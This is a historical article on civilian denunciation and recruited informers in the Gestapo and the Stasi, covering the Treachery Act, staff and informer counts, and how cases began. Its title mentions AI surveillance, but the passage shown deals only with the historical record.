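# Denunciation and civilian informers in political policing, and whether AI surveillance could replace them

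## What are denunciation, informing and political policing?

Political police, also called secret police, are state bodies that investigate opposition and disloyalty. Much of what they learn comes from civilians. A denunciation is an unsolicited report by a private person, the denouncer, to an authority about another person's alleged wrongdoing. Informers are civilians whom the police have recruited to report repeatedly and in secret. Denunciation is much older than modern police forces. *Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann, 2017) covers its use in the Spanish Inquisition of the late fifteenth century and in Russia under the first Romanov tsars. Much of the research, though, concerns two German forces: the Gestapo (*Geheime Staatspolizei*, secret state police), which served the Nazi dictatorship from 1933 to 1945, and the Stasi (from *Staatssicherheit*, state security), which served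 the ruling party of communist East Germany from 1950 to 1990.

### From a remark to a sentence

In Nazi Germany's "one-pot" charity drive, families ate a cheap stew and gave collectors the money they had saved. At one collection, somebody told a companion not to give a pfennig for "this workers' state" and called its people extortioners. The speaker got six months in prison, and in May 1934 the *Frankfurter Zeitung* reported the case under a headline about spreading atrocity stories. *Soziale Kontrolle im NS-Regime* (Ruckenbiel, 2003), a study of the Gestapo's files in Düsseldorf, cites the case without naming the speaker or whoever reported the remark. The German wording uses the familiar *du*, so the companion was probably a relative or friend.

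Political cases of this kind follow much the same steps everywhere. The state makes an act punishable, someone commits it, and a witness sees or hears it and reports it. An office sorts the report, officers investigate, and a sanction follows unless the case lapses first. Ruckenbiel found that people in Düsseldorf took their reports either directly to the Gestapo or to the ordinary police or Nazi party offices, which forwarded them. Gestapo officers then usually questioned other witnesses before the suspect. They wanted to know what had happened and how credible and politically reliable both the accuser and the accused were. If the suspect was accused of making a false statement of fact, they also tried to find out whether the statement was false.

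At least 34 per cent of the cases involved an arrest. Judges issued a warrant for just over a quarter of those arrested and refused one for 59 per cent. Interrogation could include torture, officially called "intensified interrogation". Officers beat prisoners, kept them from sleeping or left their hands tied behind their backs for long periods.

The Gestapo then closed just over a third of cases, mostly for lack of evidence or interest, and sent most of the others to the public prosecutor. According to *Enemies of the People* (Stackhouse, 2021), a supporter of the regime who had spoken in a weak moment and apologised could expect a warning, while someone who called for a change of government, swayed others or had ties to a persecuted minority went to court. The usual outcomes for individual protest were warnings, short detentions and prison terms, with a concentration camp in some cases.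 Walther Hensel, a lawyer who worked for the city of Düsseldorf and had been active in Catholic politics before 1933, was treated more harshly than usual. Gestapo men mistreated him, and in 1937 he was sentenced to two and a half years.

### Four sources of information

The rest depends on the third step, the report. A political police force can get its information from four sources.

Denouncers come to the police of their own accord, usually once, and the police have no say in whom they accuse. By contrast, the police pick their informers, a full-time officer (the handler) tells them what to find out, and the relationship may last for decades. For example, Gieseke writes in *The History of the Stasi* that investigators in Rostock found thirty-one full folders showing that the East German lawyer Schnur had worked for the Stasi since 1964 under the code names "Torsten" and "Dr. Ralf Schirmer",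 and had taken fees and awards for it. *Social Penetration and Police Action*, an article on the Gestapo, also distinguishes unsolicited denunciation from "informers with double identities". An informer needs a double identity because he can report on a circle only as long as its members take him for one of their own.

Officials with a duty to report are a separate source. In Germany after 1933, courts, local police stations and other public offices had to pass political matters to the Gestapo, and in the countryside they did so fairly often. The last source is the police's own observation, which includes shadowing, searches, opened letters, tapped telephones and what prisoners reveal under questioning. Telephone tapping played no part in the Düsseldorf protest cases. *You Know Who Else Collected Metadata* (Common Dreams, 2014) quotes the historian Gary Bruce, who lists the Stasi's main means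 of surveillance as mail, telephone and informants. The article describes these methods as surprisingly crude.

How historians classify these sources affects their counts. Someone who complained about a neighbour at the local party office was a denouncer, but the Gestapo received the complaint as a communication from the party. Ruckenbiel counts such a case as a report from the public. He also puts recruited informers under the Gestapo's "own activity", together with surveillance and interrogation. This grouping is reasonable enough for an administrative history, but it is less helpful for working out how far the police relied on civilians, because an informer is a civilian who can lie, lose interest or refuse.

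### Why talk and private conduct are hard to detect

Even in ordinary policing, officers discover relatively little by themselves. Bergemann cites studies in which citizens prompted 70, 80 or even 90 per cent of police deployments. A burglary victim will call the police, but most political offences, which Bergemann describes as statements or actions that show disagreement with an official orthodoxy, have no victim to report them. A spoken remark also leaves no trace except in the memory of those who heard it, who tend to be people the speaker trusted. Police struggle to hear such remarks themselves because people stop talking when an officer comes in.

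The same holds for much private conduct. In May 1941 the Gestapo arrested Hermann Levi, who died in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in August 1942. *Sample case file*, published by Gedenkstätte Breitenau, the memorial at the camp where he spent the summer of 1941, gives as the grounds for his arrest that he had hoarded goods in his flat, often visited German families, and used shops he was barred from. None of this had injured anybody. Police learn of visits to friends only if someone in the house, the street or the shop mentions them, or if an officer happens to be there.

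The more of ordinary life a state forbids, the more information it needs from people who witness it. Bergemann argues this about repressive states in general. Gellately (2015), in *The Gestapo*, a review of Frank McDonough's book on the force, argues it about Nazi Germany. The leadership there disliked receiving so many denunciations but decided that too many tips were better than too few.

Organised opposition groups, such as underground parties, have couriers, membership dues, meetings and duplicating machines. These leave traces, and an informer can join the group. In Düsseldorf the Gestapo usually used its paid informers against such groups and relied on the public to report individual grumblers.

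### The Treachery Act

The law that made grumbling a crime began as an emergency decree of 21 March 1933. The Reichsgesetzblatt's *Ordinance of the President to Fight Malicious Attacks on the Government* (1933) first covers the misuse of party uniforms and addresses untrue statements about the government only in its third section. The regime set up special courts to enforce the decree, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Spying on Family and Friends* (2023). Courts across Germany tried 4,466 people for this offence in 1933 and convicted 3,744.

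On 20 December 1934 a statute replaced the decree and put speech offences first. It is known in German as the *Heimtücke-Gesetz*, and English-speaking historians call it the Treachery Act, the Law against Malicious Attacks or the Malicious Gossip Law, so it can be mistaken for three different laws. The official text, the Reichsgesetzblatt's *Gesetz gegen heimtückische Angriffe auf Staat und Partei* (1934), contains two speech offences.

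Section 1 punished anyone who deliberately made or spread an untrue or grossly distorted statement of fact that could seriously harm the welfare of the Reich or the reputation of the government or the Nazi party. The penalty was up to two years in prison, with a minimum of three months if the statement was public. Someone who was grossly negligent could be fined or imprisoned for up to three months. Ruckenbiel notes that courts also applied the section to accurate statements if the regime had suppressed the facts and the accused could not prove them.

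Section 2 covers opinions. It punishes spiteful, inflammatory or "base" remarks about leading figures of the state or the party, their orders or their institutions, if the remarks could undermine the people's confidence in the leadership. The penalty is prison, and the section itself sets no maximum term. The justice minister, in agreement with Hitler's deputy as party leader, decided who counted as a leading figure. Local party bosses generally did not count, so a boss who took offence had to argue that his critic had really attacked a Nazi institution.

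The second paragraph of section 2 mattered most for denunciation. It treats a malicious private remark like a public one if the speaker "realized or should have realized" it would reach the public, in the words of the Reichsgesetzblatt in English translation. A kitchen conversation could therefore be a crime if the speaker should have expected a listener to repeat it. This was awkward for the defence, because one of the listeners had usually done so by the time a court considered the question.

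Prosecution under section 2 of the act required an order from the justice minister, who also needed the agreement of Hitler's deputy if the remarks were about a party leader. This requirement restrained the courts more than the Gestapo, which could impose its own sanctions. From 1939 the regime added wartime offences with much heavier penalties, including spreading news from foreign radio stations and "undermining military morale", for which death was the normal sentence.

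### The Gestapo, 1933 to 1945

The Gestapo grew out of the political department of the Berlin police, which had operated under constitutional limits in the Weimar Republic. *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945*, the first chapter of Stackhouse's book, traces the change through three laws. In April 1933 Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian interior ministry, turned the department into a separate force. In November he made it answerable only to himself. The SS leader Heinrich Himmler was in charge of it by February 1936, when the third law barred administrative courts from reviewing its actions. That June he took command of all German police.

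The Gestapo's main weapon was "protective custody", which meant detention without trial. The emergency decree issued after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 made this possible by suspending basic constitutional rights. In March 1937 two officers tried to arrest a woman inside a Berlin courthouse after the People's Court, the highest court for political crimes, had acquitted her. The judge sent them away, but they arrested her two days later, and the justice minister accepted this as a preventive measure that did not concern the court. The Gestapo could also warn people, drop a case or hand it to a prosecutor, and from 1939 it executed people without going through any court.

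The Gestapo's targets changed a good deal. In the Düsseldorf district, communist cases fell from 77 per cent of the files on opposition and criticism in 1933 to 18.5 per cent in 1939. By then officers had broken the communist underground, and most of these files concerned individual critics. The Gestapo also persecuted Jews and organised their deportation, pursued Jehovah's Witnesses and priests, and during the war spent much of its effort on foreign forced labourers and work discipline.

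### The Stasi, 1950 to 1990

East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) was, in its own motto, the "sword and shield" of the Socialist Unity Party, the communist party that ruled the country. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, describes it as combining a foreign intelligence service, a secret police and a criminal investigation agency with powers close to a public prosecutor's. It also checked passports at the border and supplied bodyguards. The East German constitution guaranteed civil rights, but the Stasi opened letters and tapped telephones, and citizens could not challenge it in court. When it ended, it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators (*Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter*, or IM), its term for several kinds of registered secret helper, most of them informers.

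The Stasi investigated political crimes and influenced the courts that tried them. Many of its targets were never tried, because it could also have people removed from their posts or work covertly to demoralise them, a practice it called *Zersetzung* (decomposition). A case from 1985 gives an idea of how little could prompt an investigation. A forty-year-old named Radulovic wanted to have a booklet posted to recipients in the West and had not asked for permission. According to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, officers opened an operation code-named "Schreiber" (writer) to prove "illegal establishment of contact" and searched his private and working life for earlier irregularities.

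### Which files survive

In the last weeks of the war the Nazi authorities burned what records they could, and bombing destroyed more. Three large collections of Gestapo case files survived. Gellately puts them at about 70,000 files in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer. A more recent count in *Aller Dienst an der Grenze ist staatspolizeilicher Dienst* (2018) puts Düsseldorf at more than 71,000 and Würzburg at about 25,000. The Düsseldorf files survived by luck. Officers had moved them to the Wewelsburg concentration camp where, according to Stackhouse, they burned papers for days until American troops arrived.

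These files have been open to researchers since 1945, but for decades most historians ignored them and repeated the old picture of an all-seeing Gestapo. Nearly everything now known about denunciation under Nazism rests on these files, which come from only a few regions. One of them, the Düsseldorf district, was more industrial than most, heavily Catholic and cooler towards the Nazis than the country as a whole. Officers also wrote the files for their own purposes. In May 1936 headquarters forbade any written record of "intensified interrogation", so a recorded confession may have been obtained by a beating that the file omits.

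Stasi staff shredded and burned files from the autumn of 1989 until civil rights activists occupied the buildings. About 325,000 linear feet of paper survived, along with about 39 million index cards and more than 15,500 bags of scraps. Since 1992 people have been able to read their own files and learn who informed on them. The collection has belonged to the Bundesarchiv since June 2021. It includes the files that handlers kept on their informers and on people they had tried and failed to recruit, so historians can study recruitment through the handlers' own records. The surviving Gestapo collections, by contrast, consist mainly of files on suspects, in which the denouncer appears for a page or two.

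Neither archive records remarks that no listener reported, because a file begins only when information reaches an office. Historians call these unreported cases. Without an estimate of their number, historians cannot tell from the denunciations on file how common denouncing was.

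## How many officers and informers did the secret police have?

Historians can count a secret police force's staff from its payroll and, with more difficulty, its informers from its registers. The two totals allow a rough test of the common claim that secret police relied more on informers than on large staffs. If the claim is right, there should be few officers relative to the population and a great many informers.

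### The Gestapo's numbers

The Gestapo had about 6,500 staff in March 1937, according to *Gestapo*, an article on Przystanek Historia, the history website of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance. The historian Gary Bruce, in a chapter of *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014), cites a pre-war figure of 7,000 from Gellately. Germany then had some 67 million inhabitants, so either figure gives roughly one Gestapo employee per 10,000 residents, the ratio historians often quote.

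The ratio varied by place and date. Klaus-Michael Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action* gives one officer per 25,000 people in Prussia in 1935, and one per 10,500 in heavily industrial Saxony a year or two later. The figure of 10,000 also counts clerks as detectives, and it is uncertain how many of the staff were investigators. Otto Ohlendorf, who had run the domestic intelligence service of the SS, agreed with the Gestapo's defence counsel at Nuremberg that a "considerable percentage" of Gestapo officials were purely administrative, according to a trial transcript on the French history website PHDN. The phrase is vague, and the lawyer had a motive to make the clerks seem numerous. If, for illustration, a third of the 1937 staff did office work, there was one investigator for about every 15,000 residents.

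However, the staff total understates the police manpower behind a political case, because the Gestapo law of February 1936 obliged the criminal police and the uniformed police to assist Gestapo officers. Przystanek Historia explains that this could mean finding out where someone lived, watching a suspect, or carrying out the arrest and interrogation.

The Gestapo grew quickly during the war, to 15,000 by September 1941 and, by its headquarters' own count, 31,374 on 1 January 1944. By then its officers were spread across most of occupied Europe, and many were poorly trained. Mallmann notes that only a quarter of the roughly 2,200 German security policemen in France in December 1943 were trained criminal investigators. The others were emergency recruits who had just finished a crash course. Even if all 31,374 had served at home, among about 80 million people, there would have been only one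 for every 2,500 residents. Much larger totals still circulate, including 40,000 for 1939, but they are hard to reconcile with the headquarters count, which was lower even in 1944.

The Gestapo had few officers, which fits the claim, but it also had few recruited informers. In 1943 and 1944 the Nuremberg-Fürth office, which covered 2.7 million people in northern Bavaria, had between 80 and 100 informers, or about one for every 30,000 residents. The Frankfurt office had about 100 and the Saarbrücken office 50. Mallmann concludes that Gestapo officers outnumbered their informers in all three districts. The claim therefore holds for the Gestapo only if "informers" includes denouncers, who do not appear in any register.

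### The Stasi's full-time staff

The Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of about 16.4 million people. That was one for every 180 residents, about 55 times the density of the pre-war Gestapo. At that ratio, Germany in 1937 would have needed about 370,000 Gestapo staff. Thomson (2024), in *The German Democratic Republic*, calls the Stasi the largest secret police force in Cold War Central and Eastern Europe. The publisher of Gieseke's history calls it the largest in the world per head by the 1980s.

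Bruce warns against reading the total as a count of spies, since it includes every employee, even night watchmen at remote rural posts. He studied two of the Stasi's district offices, the lowest level of the organisation. The Perleberg office, north-west of Berlin, had 53 staff in 1989. Of these, 24 worked on surveillance, and most of the others were clerks and guards. At the Gransee office, north of Berlin, 17 of the 35 staff worked on surveillance.

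Perleberg had some 90,000 inhabitants by Bruce's count, or one Stasi employee per 1,700 residents and one surveillance officer per 3,750. The local office therefore had far fewer staff per resident than the national average suggests. If Perleberg was typical, district offices employed only about a tenth of the Stasi's staff. The rest included staff at headquarters, in the regional administrations, in foreign intelligence and at passport controls, as well as bodyguards.

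The Stasi's Perleberg office had about 624 informers in 1988, or 26 for each surveillance officer. District offices like Perleberg ran more than half of all the Stasi's informers. The local figures therefore fit the claim much better than the national totals do.

### How many unofficial collaborators?

The usual figure for the Stasi's unofficial collaborators is 189,000, or one for every 87 residents. It comes from Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a historian at the archive that held the Stasi's files. When he published his study, the accepted estimate was 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). He also estimated that 620,000 people had worked undercover for the Stasi at some point, about 12,000 of them West Germans.

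His main source was the Stasi's last statistical return, for 31 December 1988, which listed registered files by category. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, 173,000 of the 189,000 belonged to the domestic units. The foreign intelligence service ran another 13,400 inside East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany, which leaves about 1,000 in smaller groups.

In February 2013 Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian at the same archive, published *Stasi konkret*, in which he argued that the Stasi had 109,000 informers. The federal government had to respond to this in parliament, and its answer, the Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), shows where the two totals differ.

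| Group | Files at the end of 1988 | In Kowalczuk's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Informers in the main categories | 109,281 | Yes |
| People who provided a flat, address or telephone (IMK) | about 30,000 | No |
| "Societal collaborators for security" (GMS) | about 33,000 | No |
| Collaborators of the foreign intelligence service | about 15,000 | Not added |

Kowalczuk excluded the IMK and GMS, pointing out that the Stasi's own analysts left them out of their yearly overviews for the minister, Erich Mielke. Most IMK files concerned flats where handlers met their informers. He argued that the tenant was often a Stasi officer under a false identity or an informer already registered in another category, and in such cases the file did not represent an additional person. The GMS were citizens known for their loyalty to the state, many of them managers or officials. According to Kowalczuk, many dealt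 with the Stasi much as any functionary would in his job.

The larger total may also count the 15,000 foreign intelligence collaborators twice, because the government conceded that the 109,281 might already include them.

### What the archive's check found

The BStU, the federal agency then in charge of the Stasi files, tested Kowalczuk's first two objections against those files and published the results in *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), written by Roger Engelmann. Researchers picked 872 files on safe flats and similar arrangements from Stasi headquarters and the Berlin and Schwerin regions. They could use only 502, because the others were missing, damaged or too badly kept.

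In 245 of these, or 49 per cent, there was no real collaborator. The Stasi had obtained the flat through an agreement with another institution, or an officer had rented it under a cover story. Most such flats had probably dropped out of the statistics by 1988, so the finding supports Kowalczuk less strongly than it seems to and does not show that half of the 30,000 did not exist. In April 1983 the Stasi had changed its rules so that a flat without a collaborator no longer counted as a collaborator, and officers then went through the old files and registered these flats again. The researchers checked 182 index cards and found only four mistakes. The return for 1988 lists 6,503 flats and other premises without a collaborator separately from 25,730 with one.

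That still leaves a gap between half in the sample and a fifth in the return. Engelmann suspected that Stasi officers caused it. They had the files that were still active in the autumn of 1989 in their offices, and may have destroyed more of those that named a real person. This is plausible but unproven, and the index cards are better evidence.

Double registration was a small problem, with unconfirmed hints of it in 2 to 3 per cent of the usable files. But in 135 of the 257 cases with a real collaborator, one file covered at least two people, because the Stasi had also signed up a partner or, once, a son. Some people in this group did more than hand over a key. Seventy-one of the 257 files contained reports to the Stasi, and 33 of those files included information about individuals.

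The archive examined all 144 GMS who were active in the district of Nordhausen at the end of 1988. Here there was more evidence for Kowalczuk's objection. Thirteen files contained no reports, and another 51 people had reported only on matters at work. Only about a third of the 144 had signed a commitment to work with the Stasi. But 43 of the 144, or 30 per cent, had also passed on information from their free time, which went well beyond the duties of most jobs.

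Engelmann concluded that the uncertainties did not justify excluding either category, and that nobody could subtract the doubtful cases precisely. As a rough indication of scale, if 30 per cent of all GMS reported on private life and 28 per cent of all IMK supplied reports, adding them to Kowalczuk's 109,000 gives about 127,000. The samples are too small and too local to support this as an estimate, and the total leaves out anyone who informed only on colleagues.

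Part of the disagreement is about how to define "collaborator". The law on the Stasi files covers anyone who agreed to supply the Stasi with information, and a Berlin court applied it to people who knowingly provided a meeting place, reasoning that they at least told the Stasi when the flat was free. That definition suits an archive that has to tell employers and victims what a file contains, but counting the East Germans who spied on their neighbours requires a narrower one. Bruce, writing in Spiekermann, keeps the larger total but says that the IMK and GMS, whom he puts at roughly 40 per cent of the domestic network, were not direct agents of repression in the way ordinary informers were.

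### Registered and active informers

Even the 109,000 figure is a count of files. Engelmann thought one of the worst defects of the statistics was that they always included many inactive informers. He wrote that anyone who has worked with the files knows many of them lay untouched for long periods in officers' steel cabinets.

Perleberg's records show that officers there held 2,168 meetings with their 624 informers in 1988, an average of three or four per informer. The Gestapo also had informers who contributed little, though on a smaller scale. In April 1942 its Düsseldorf office complained that some branches kept informers on the books even though their information did not justify it.

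Some informers also mattered far more than others. The Stasi reserved one category, the IMB, for informers who could have dealings with opposition circles or Western intelligence officers. Müller-Enbergs said in a talk that there were only about 3,900 of them at the end, according to the Gedenkbibliothek's account, *Deutschland, einig Spitzel-Land* (2010). That is about 2 per cent of the 189,000 informers.

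The registers also omit people who did inform. Bruce describes a "shadow army" of unregistered contact persons, among them factory managers, school principals, landlords and hospital directors, who regularly gave officers information. In the late 1980s at least 40 per cent of the Perleberg office's monitoring operations began with a tip from a contact person or with intercepted mail. The total also excludes the informers of the ordinary criminal police. The figure of 189,000 therefore overstates the number of active registered informers but understates how many people passed information to the authorities.

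### Large staffs and large networks

None of the corrections changes the order of magnitude. The Stasi had one registered informer for every 150 residents by Kowalczuk's figure, or one for every 87 by Müller-Enbergs's. The Gestapo in northern Bavaria had one for about every 30,000.

Other communist states had smaller networks. Müller-Enbergs gave a ratio of one collaborator to 234 inhabitants for Poland and one to 89 for East Germany, evidently using a slightly larger population figure for the latter. The comparison is only approximate because the Gedenkbibliothek account doesn't give a year for the Polish figure or specify which kinds of helper it includes. If the Polish figure includes many kinds of helper, East Germany had considerably more collaborators per inhabitant even by Kowalczuk's total.

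The claim about informers and large staffs is therefore only half true of the Stasi. It had more informers than employees, by about two to one on the larger count and 1.2 to one on the smaller, but it also had an enormous staff. More informers required more staff, because every informer needed a handler to recruit him, meet him and write up what he said. Main Department I, which watched the East German armed forces, had 2,223 posts in 1989, and according to the Stasi-Mediathek half were for officers who ran informers. Two years earlier the department had 22,585 informers, or about 20 for each handler's post. At that rate a network of 189,000 would need more than 9,000 handlers, more than the whole Gestapo employed before the war.

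## How did cases reach the Gestapo?

The Gestapo had so few officers and recruited informers that it had to learn of most offences from other sources. Several historians have gone through case files to see how each investigation began. The share they found to have started with a report from the public ranges from 26 to about 80 per cent, mostly because they chose different files and classified them differently.

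### Mann's sample from Düsseldorf

The German sociologist Reinhard Mann sorted 825 cases from the Düsseldorf Gestapo's files on individuals by what had prompted the Gestapo to act. He could also consult court records for about a quarter of them. He published this early count in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion* (1979), and later writers have often reused it.

| How the Gestapo learned of the case | Cases | Share |
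|---|---|---|
| Reports from the population | 213 | 26% |
| Information from other policing organisations | 139 | 17% |
| The Gestapo's own observations and its informers | 127 | 15% |
| Statements made under interrogation | 110 | 13% |
| Information from local and state authorities | 57 | 7% |
| Information from Nazi organisations | 52 | 6% |
| Information from firms | 24 | 3% |
| Not recorded | 103 | 13% |

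Reports from the public were the largest single source, but roughly three-quarters of the files list some other source or none. Mann thought the public's true share was higher. He argued that local party branches must have got much of their information from residents. Many files also open with a stock phrase meaning roughly "it has come to our notice here", and when he found nothing more specific, he classed the case under the Gestapo's own observations. He therefore estimated that the public had prompted at least a third of all cases.

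His table allows a rough check on that estimate. If every case from a Nazi organisation had begun with a private tip, the share would rise to 32 per cent, and adding all the cases from firms would bring it to 35. For the share to reach a third, either nearly all of these cases must have begun with private tips, or a fair number of those recorded as the Gestapo's "own observations" must have. Either is plausible, but the estimate remains a guess.

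The sample is a bigger problem. According to the archive's description of the data, published as Mann's *The Sociology of Resistance against National Socialism* (1990), the 825 people came from a local file of about 5,000. Mann drew some of them at random and found others by snowball sampling, following links from one suspect to the next. Ruckenbiel, who later documented the data set, adds that for some groups Mann collected every case. He considers these methods reasonable for Mann's purposes, but says many of the resulting figures cannot represent Düsseldorf as a whole. Snowball sampling probably brought in too many members of organised groups, since they knew one another, and cases against such groups often began with what one prisoner said about another. If so, 26 per cent is too low by an unknown amount.

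### Grumblers in the same archive

In his own study of the same archive, Ruckenbiel found that reports or tips from the public had started 73 per cent of cases. He left out organised resistance. For the city he drew a random sample from about 1,500 index cards filed under "treachery" and "opposition", and for the rural districts of Kleve and Geldern he took every such case. Of the resulting 331 cases, 241 began with the public, 54 began with information from an institution, and 36 had an unknown source. Without the unknown cases, the public's share would be 82 per cent.

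The two Düsseldorf figures can be reconciled, because Ruckenbiel's covers only criticism and unorganised opposition, while Mann's covers a wider range of cases. Ruckenbiel's 1,500 cards make up about 30 per cent of the city's index, and the communists take up another 1,050. If Mann's sample had the same mix, about 250 of his 825 cases would concern criticism and unorganised opposition, and at Ruckenbiel's rate the public would have reported some 180 of these. Only about 30 of Mann's 213 reports would then remain, enough to account for 6 per cent of the other cases. If the public reported a third of all cases, which is Mann's higher estimate, the figure for the other cases would be 16 per cent. The snowball sampling makes the assumption about the mix shaky, so these are orders of magnitude at best. They suggest that private people reported most of the grumblers the Gestapo knew about and only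 a small minority of its other suspects.

Few of these people hid their identity from the police. Mann found that 52 per cent of the reports were oral and 33 per cent written. Only seven of the 213 were anonymous. In Ruckenbiel's cases, 6 per cent were anonymous or "confidential", which usually meant that the Gestapo knew the person's name but kept it out of the file.

### Forbidden contact with Jews and Polish workers

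Gellately mainly studied offences of forbidden contact, such as "race defilement" (*Rassenschande*), the Nazi term for sexual relations between Jews and non-Jewish Germans. In the Würzburg files for 1933 to 1945, 57 per cent of race defilement cases began with a denunciation from the population, according to Lessmann's review of Gellately's *The Gestapo and German Society* (1991). The review also gives 26 per cent for Düsseldorf, but Gellately took that figure from Mann, so it is not independent confirmation.

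During the war the regime also punished Germans for friendly or sexual relations with Polish labourers. Gellately sampled files on this offence from Lower Franconia (the region around Würzburg), the Palatinate and the Rhine-Ruhr area. According to a University of Oregon teaching page with his results, voluntary denunciation was the largest source of cases in nearly all the regions. None of the cases came from direct observation by the Gestapo.

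Ruckenbiel suspects that people denounced such contacts more readily than grumbling. The accused either belonged to a group the regime had already excluded or associated with its members, so denouncers had less reason to fear their neighbours' anger. This mattered particularly in villages, where someone who reported a popular farmer for a joke would have to go on living next to him.

Studies of other regions fit this picture. In his article on the Gestapo, Mallmann compares research on Lower Franconia, the Saarland, Schleswig-Holstein and the Rhineland town of Krefeld. The cases involved Treachery Act offences, race defilement, forbidden contact with foreigners and listening to foreign radio stations. Private denunciations led to between 55 and 80 per cent of the charges. The Lower Franconian evidence overlaps with Gellately's because both use the Würzburg files.

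The Krefeld evidence comes from Bernward Dörner's work on the Treachery Act. Dörner and Eric Johnson, an American historian who also studied the Krefeld Gestapo, both object to accounts that shift the blame for the terror from the Gestapo's officers to ordinary Germans. Percentages of this kind cannot settle that dispute, because in them the file of a grumbler who was let off with a warning counts the same as the file of someone who died in a camp.

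| Place | Offence | Share begun by reports from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf | Political cases of all kinds | 26%, or at least a third by Mann's estimate |
| Düsseldorf, Kleve and Geldern | Treachery Act and unorganised opposition | 73% |
| Würzburg | Race defilement | 57% |
| Lower Franconia, Saarland, Krefeld, Schleswig-Holstein | Treachery Act, race defilement, contact with foreigners, foreign radio | 55–80% |
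| Lower Franconia, Palatinate, Rhine-Ruhr | Contact with Polish workers | Largest single source in nearly all regions |

### Why the shares differ

The type of offence explains most of the difference. Every high figure in the table is for something people did or said in front of others, while Mann's sample includes underground communists. Even so, the charge on a file doesn't always show what the suspect had done. According to *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945*, once the Gestapo had broken the communist underground, it could silence even committed opponents by charging them with malicious gossip instead of the more serious offence of conspiracy. Some of the "grumblers" in the later files were therefore people the police had been watching for years.

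Another part of the difference comes from files that do not make clear how the case began. Some of these omissions were deliberate. Ruckenbiel found an instruction telling officers to write "confidential findings" instead of mentioning intercepted letters or tapped telephones, since a prosecutor might read the file. The word "confidential" could also conceal a professional informer. A case with a vague opening might therefore have started with a neighbour, an informer or an intercepted letter, and researchers who assign all such cases to one category will get a different percentage from those who leave them out.

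Researchers must also decide how to classify reports that passed through another office. In September 1937, the head of a Düsseldorf party branch handed the Gestapo two caricatures, one of Hitler, that a more junior party official had passed to him. When officers questioned the man who owned the drawings, he accused a painter he knew of making them. Formally, the case began with information from a Nazi organisation, but a private person made the accusation, during an interrogation. Mann describes the case as private denunciation, which seems right.

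Reports often reached the Gestapo indirectly like this. Exactly a third of Mann's 213 reports came through local Nazi organisations. Of 150 reports from the public in Ruckenbiel's Düsseldorf sample, only 64 went first to the Gestapo, the SS or military counterintelligence. Another 31 went first to party organisations, 27 to the ordinary police, a mayor or a district administrator, and 14 to employers or the German Labour Front, the Nazi organisation that had replaced the trade unions. If Ruckenbiel had credited forwarded reports to the office that forwarded them, the public's share in Düsseldorf would have fallen by about half.

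Mann's figures can be recalculated in the same way. Counting only reports that did not pass through a Nazi organisation puts the public's share at 17 per cent. Including cases from party organisations and firms, and excluding files with no recorded source, raises it to 40 per cent. Both calculations use the same files, so any comparison between two studies needs to begin with their coding rules. The broader count is better for judging how far the police depended on civilians, because it includes complaints that a party office merely passed on.

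Officials are harder to classify. The civil service law of January 1937 obliged them to report anything that might endanger the Reich or the party, even if they had learned of it off duty. A postal official who reported a neighbour's remark was therefore meeting a legal obligation, though he had heard it in his private life and could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out.

The studies also differ on when people reported most. Mann's numbers rise from 1939, peak in 1941 and fall steeply from 1942. Ruckenbiel puts the peak just before the war and at its start, and attributes the later fall to the regime's loss of legitimacy and harsh wartime sentences. In the regions Mallmann compares, denunciations peaked in 1943 and 1944. His comparison includes listening to foreign radio and contact with foreign workers, which gave people new things to report during the war, whereas Ruckenbiel's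 selection only partly covers radio offences. Düsseldorf had also lost nearly half its inhabitants by 1944, and files from the last two years were the most likely to disappear. The fall in Düsseldorf is therefore weak evidence that Germans in general had become less willing to denounce.

### Reports that stopped at the party office

Gisela Diewald-Kerkmann started her study of Lippe, a small and largely rural territory in north-western Germany, from Nazi party files rather than Gestapo files. Party files cannot show what share of Gestapo cases began with a denunciation, but they show what happened to complaints before they reached the Gestapo, and to those that never reached it.

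According to Ruckenbiel's summary of her work, local and regional party offices were the main recipients of denunciations there. She suspects that the district leadership often investigated cases itself. It could drop the matter, write a ruinous assessment of the person's political reliability or get an employer to dismiss him. From 1939 this increasingly strained the party's relations with the Gestapo. In December 1938 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy as party leader, had already forbidden party offices to conduct inquiries that were the Gestapo's business, which suggests that they had not been passing every case on.

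The same habit may explain why block wardens in Düsseldorf very rarely appear in Ruckenbiel's files as the people who passed on a report. The party divided the city into 3,450 blocks, each with a warden who was supposed to know the residents and their opinions. The wardens' immediate superiors, the cell leaders, passed on reports six times, and the heads of party branches did so fourteen times. Wardens may have sent residents on to the branch leader or dealt with complaints informally, though the files don't show which. The files give little support to the idea that block wardens supplied the Gestapo with most of its cases, although popular accounts of Nazi Germany often give them a central part in surveillance.

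Fewer cases reached the Gestapo from the countryside. Ruckenbiel's figures give about 2.8 cases of criticism or opposition per 1,000 inhabitants in Düsseldorf, 1.0 in the small towns of Kleve and Geldern, and 0.6 in the villages. Historians had generally assumed the opposite, since villagers know so much about one another. Ruckenbiel argues that this familiarity gave villagers other ways of dealing with an offender and more to lose by denouncing him. This explanation is reasonable, but the Gestapo was also further away, and some village files may have gone missing as they passed through the local police and the district administration. If party offices in these districts behaved like those in Lippe, the villages may have produced more denunciations than the Gestapo's files suggest.

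### The Gestapo's own informers

Denunciations were of little use against people who hid their activities from their neighbours. Mallmann observes that the public usually noticed resistance only once it was in the open. A university caretaker in Munich reported members of the White Rose, a student resistance group, after they had thrown leaflets into the atrium. Helene Schwärzel recognised the fugitive Carl Goerdeler, one of the conspirators against Hitler, at a country inn when his picture was already on wanted posters. Following suspects took a lot of manpower and usually failed, so the Gestapo did it only occasionally, late in an investigation. To get inside a secret group, it needed recruited informers, whom it called V-Leute (short for *Vertrauensleute*, "trusted persons").

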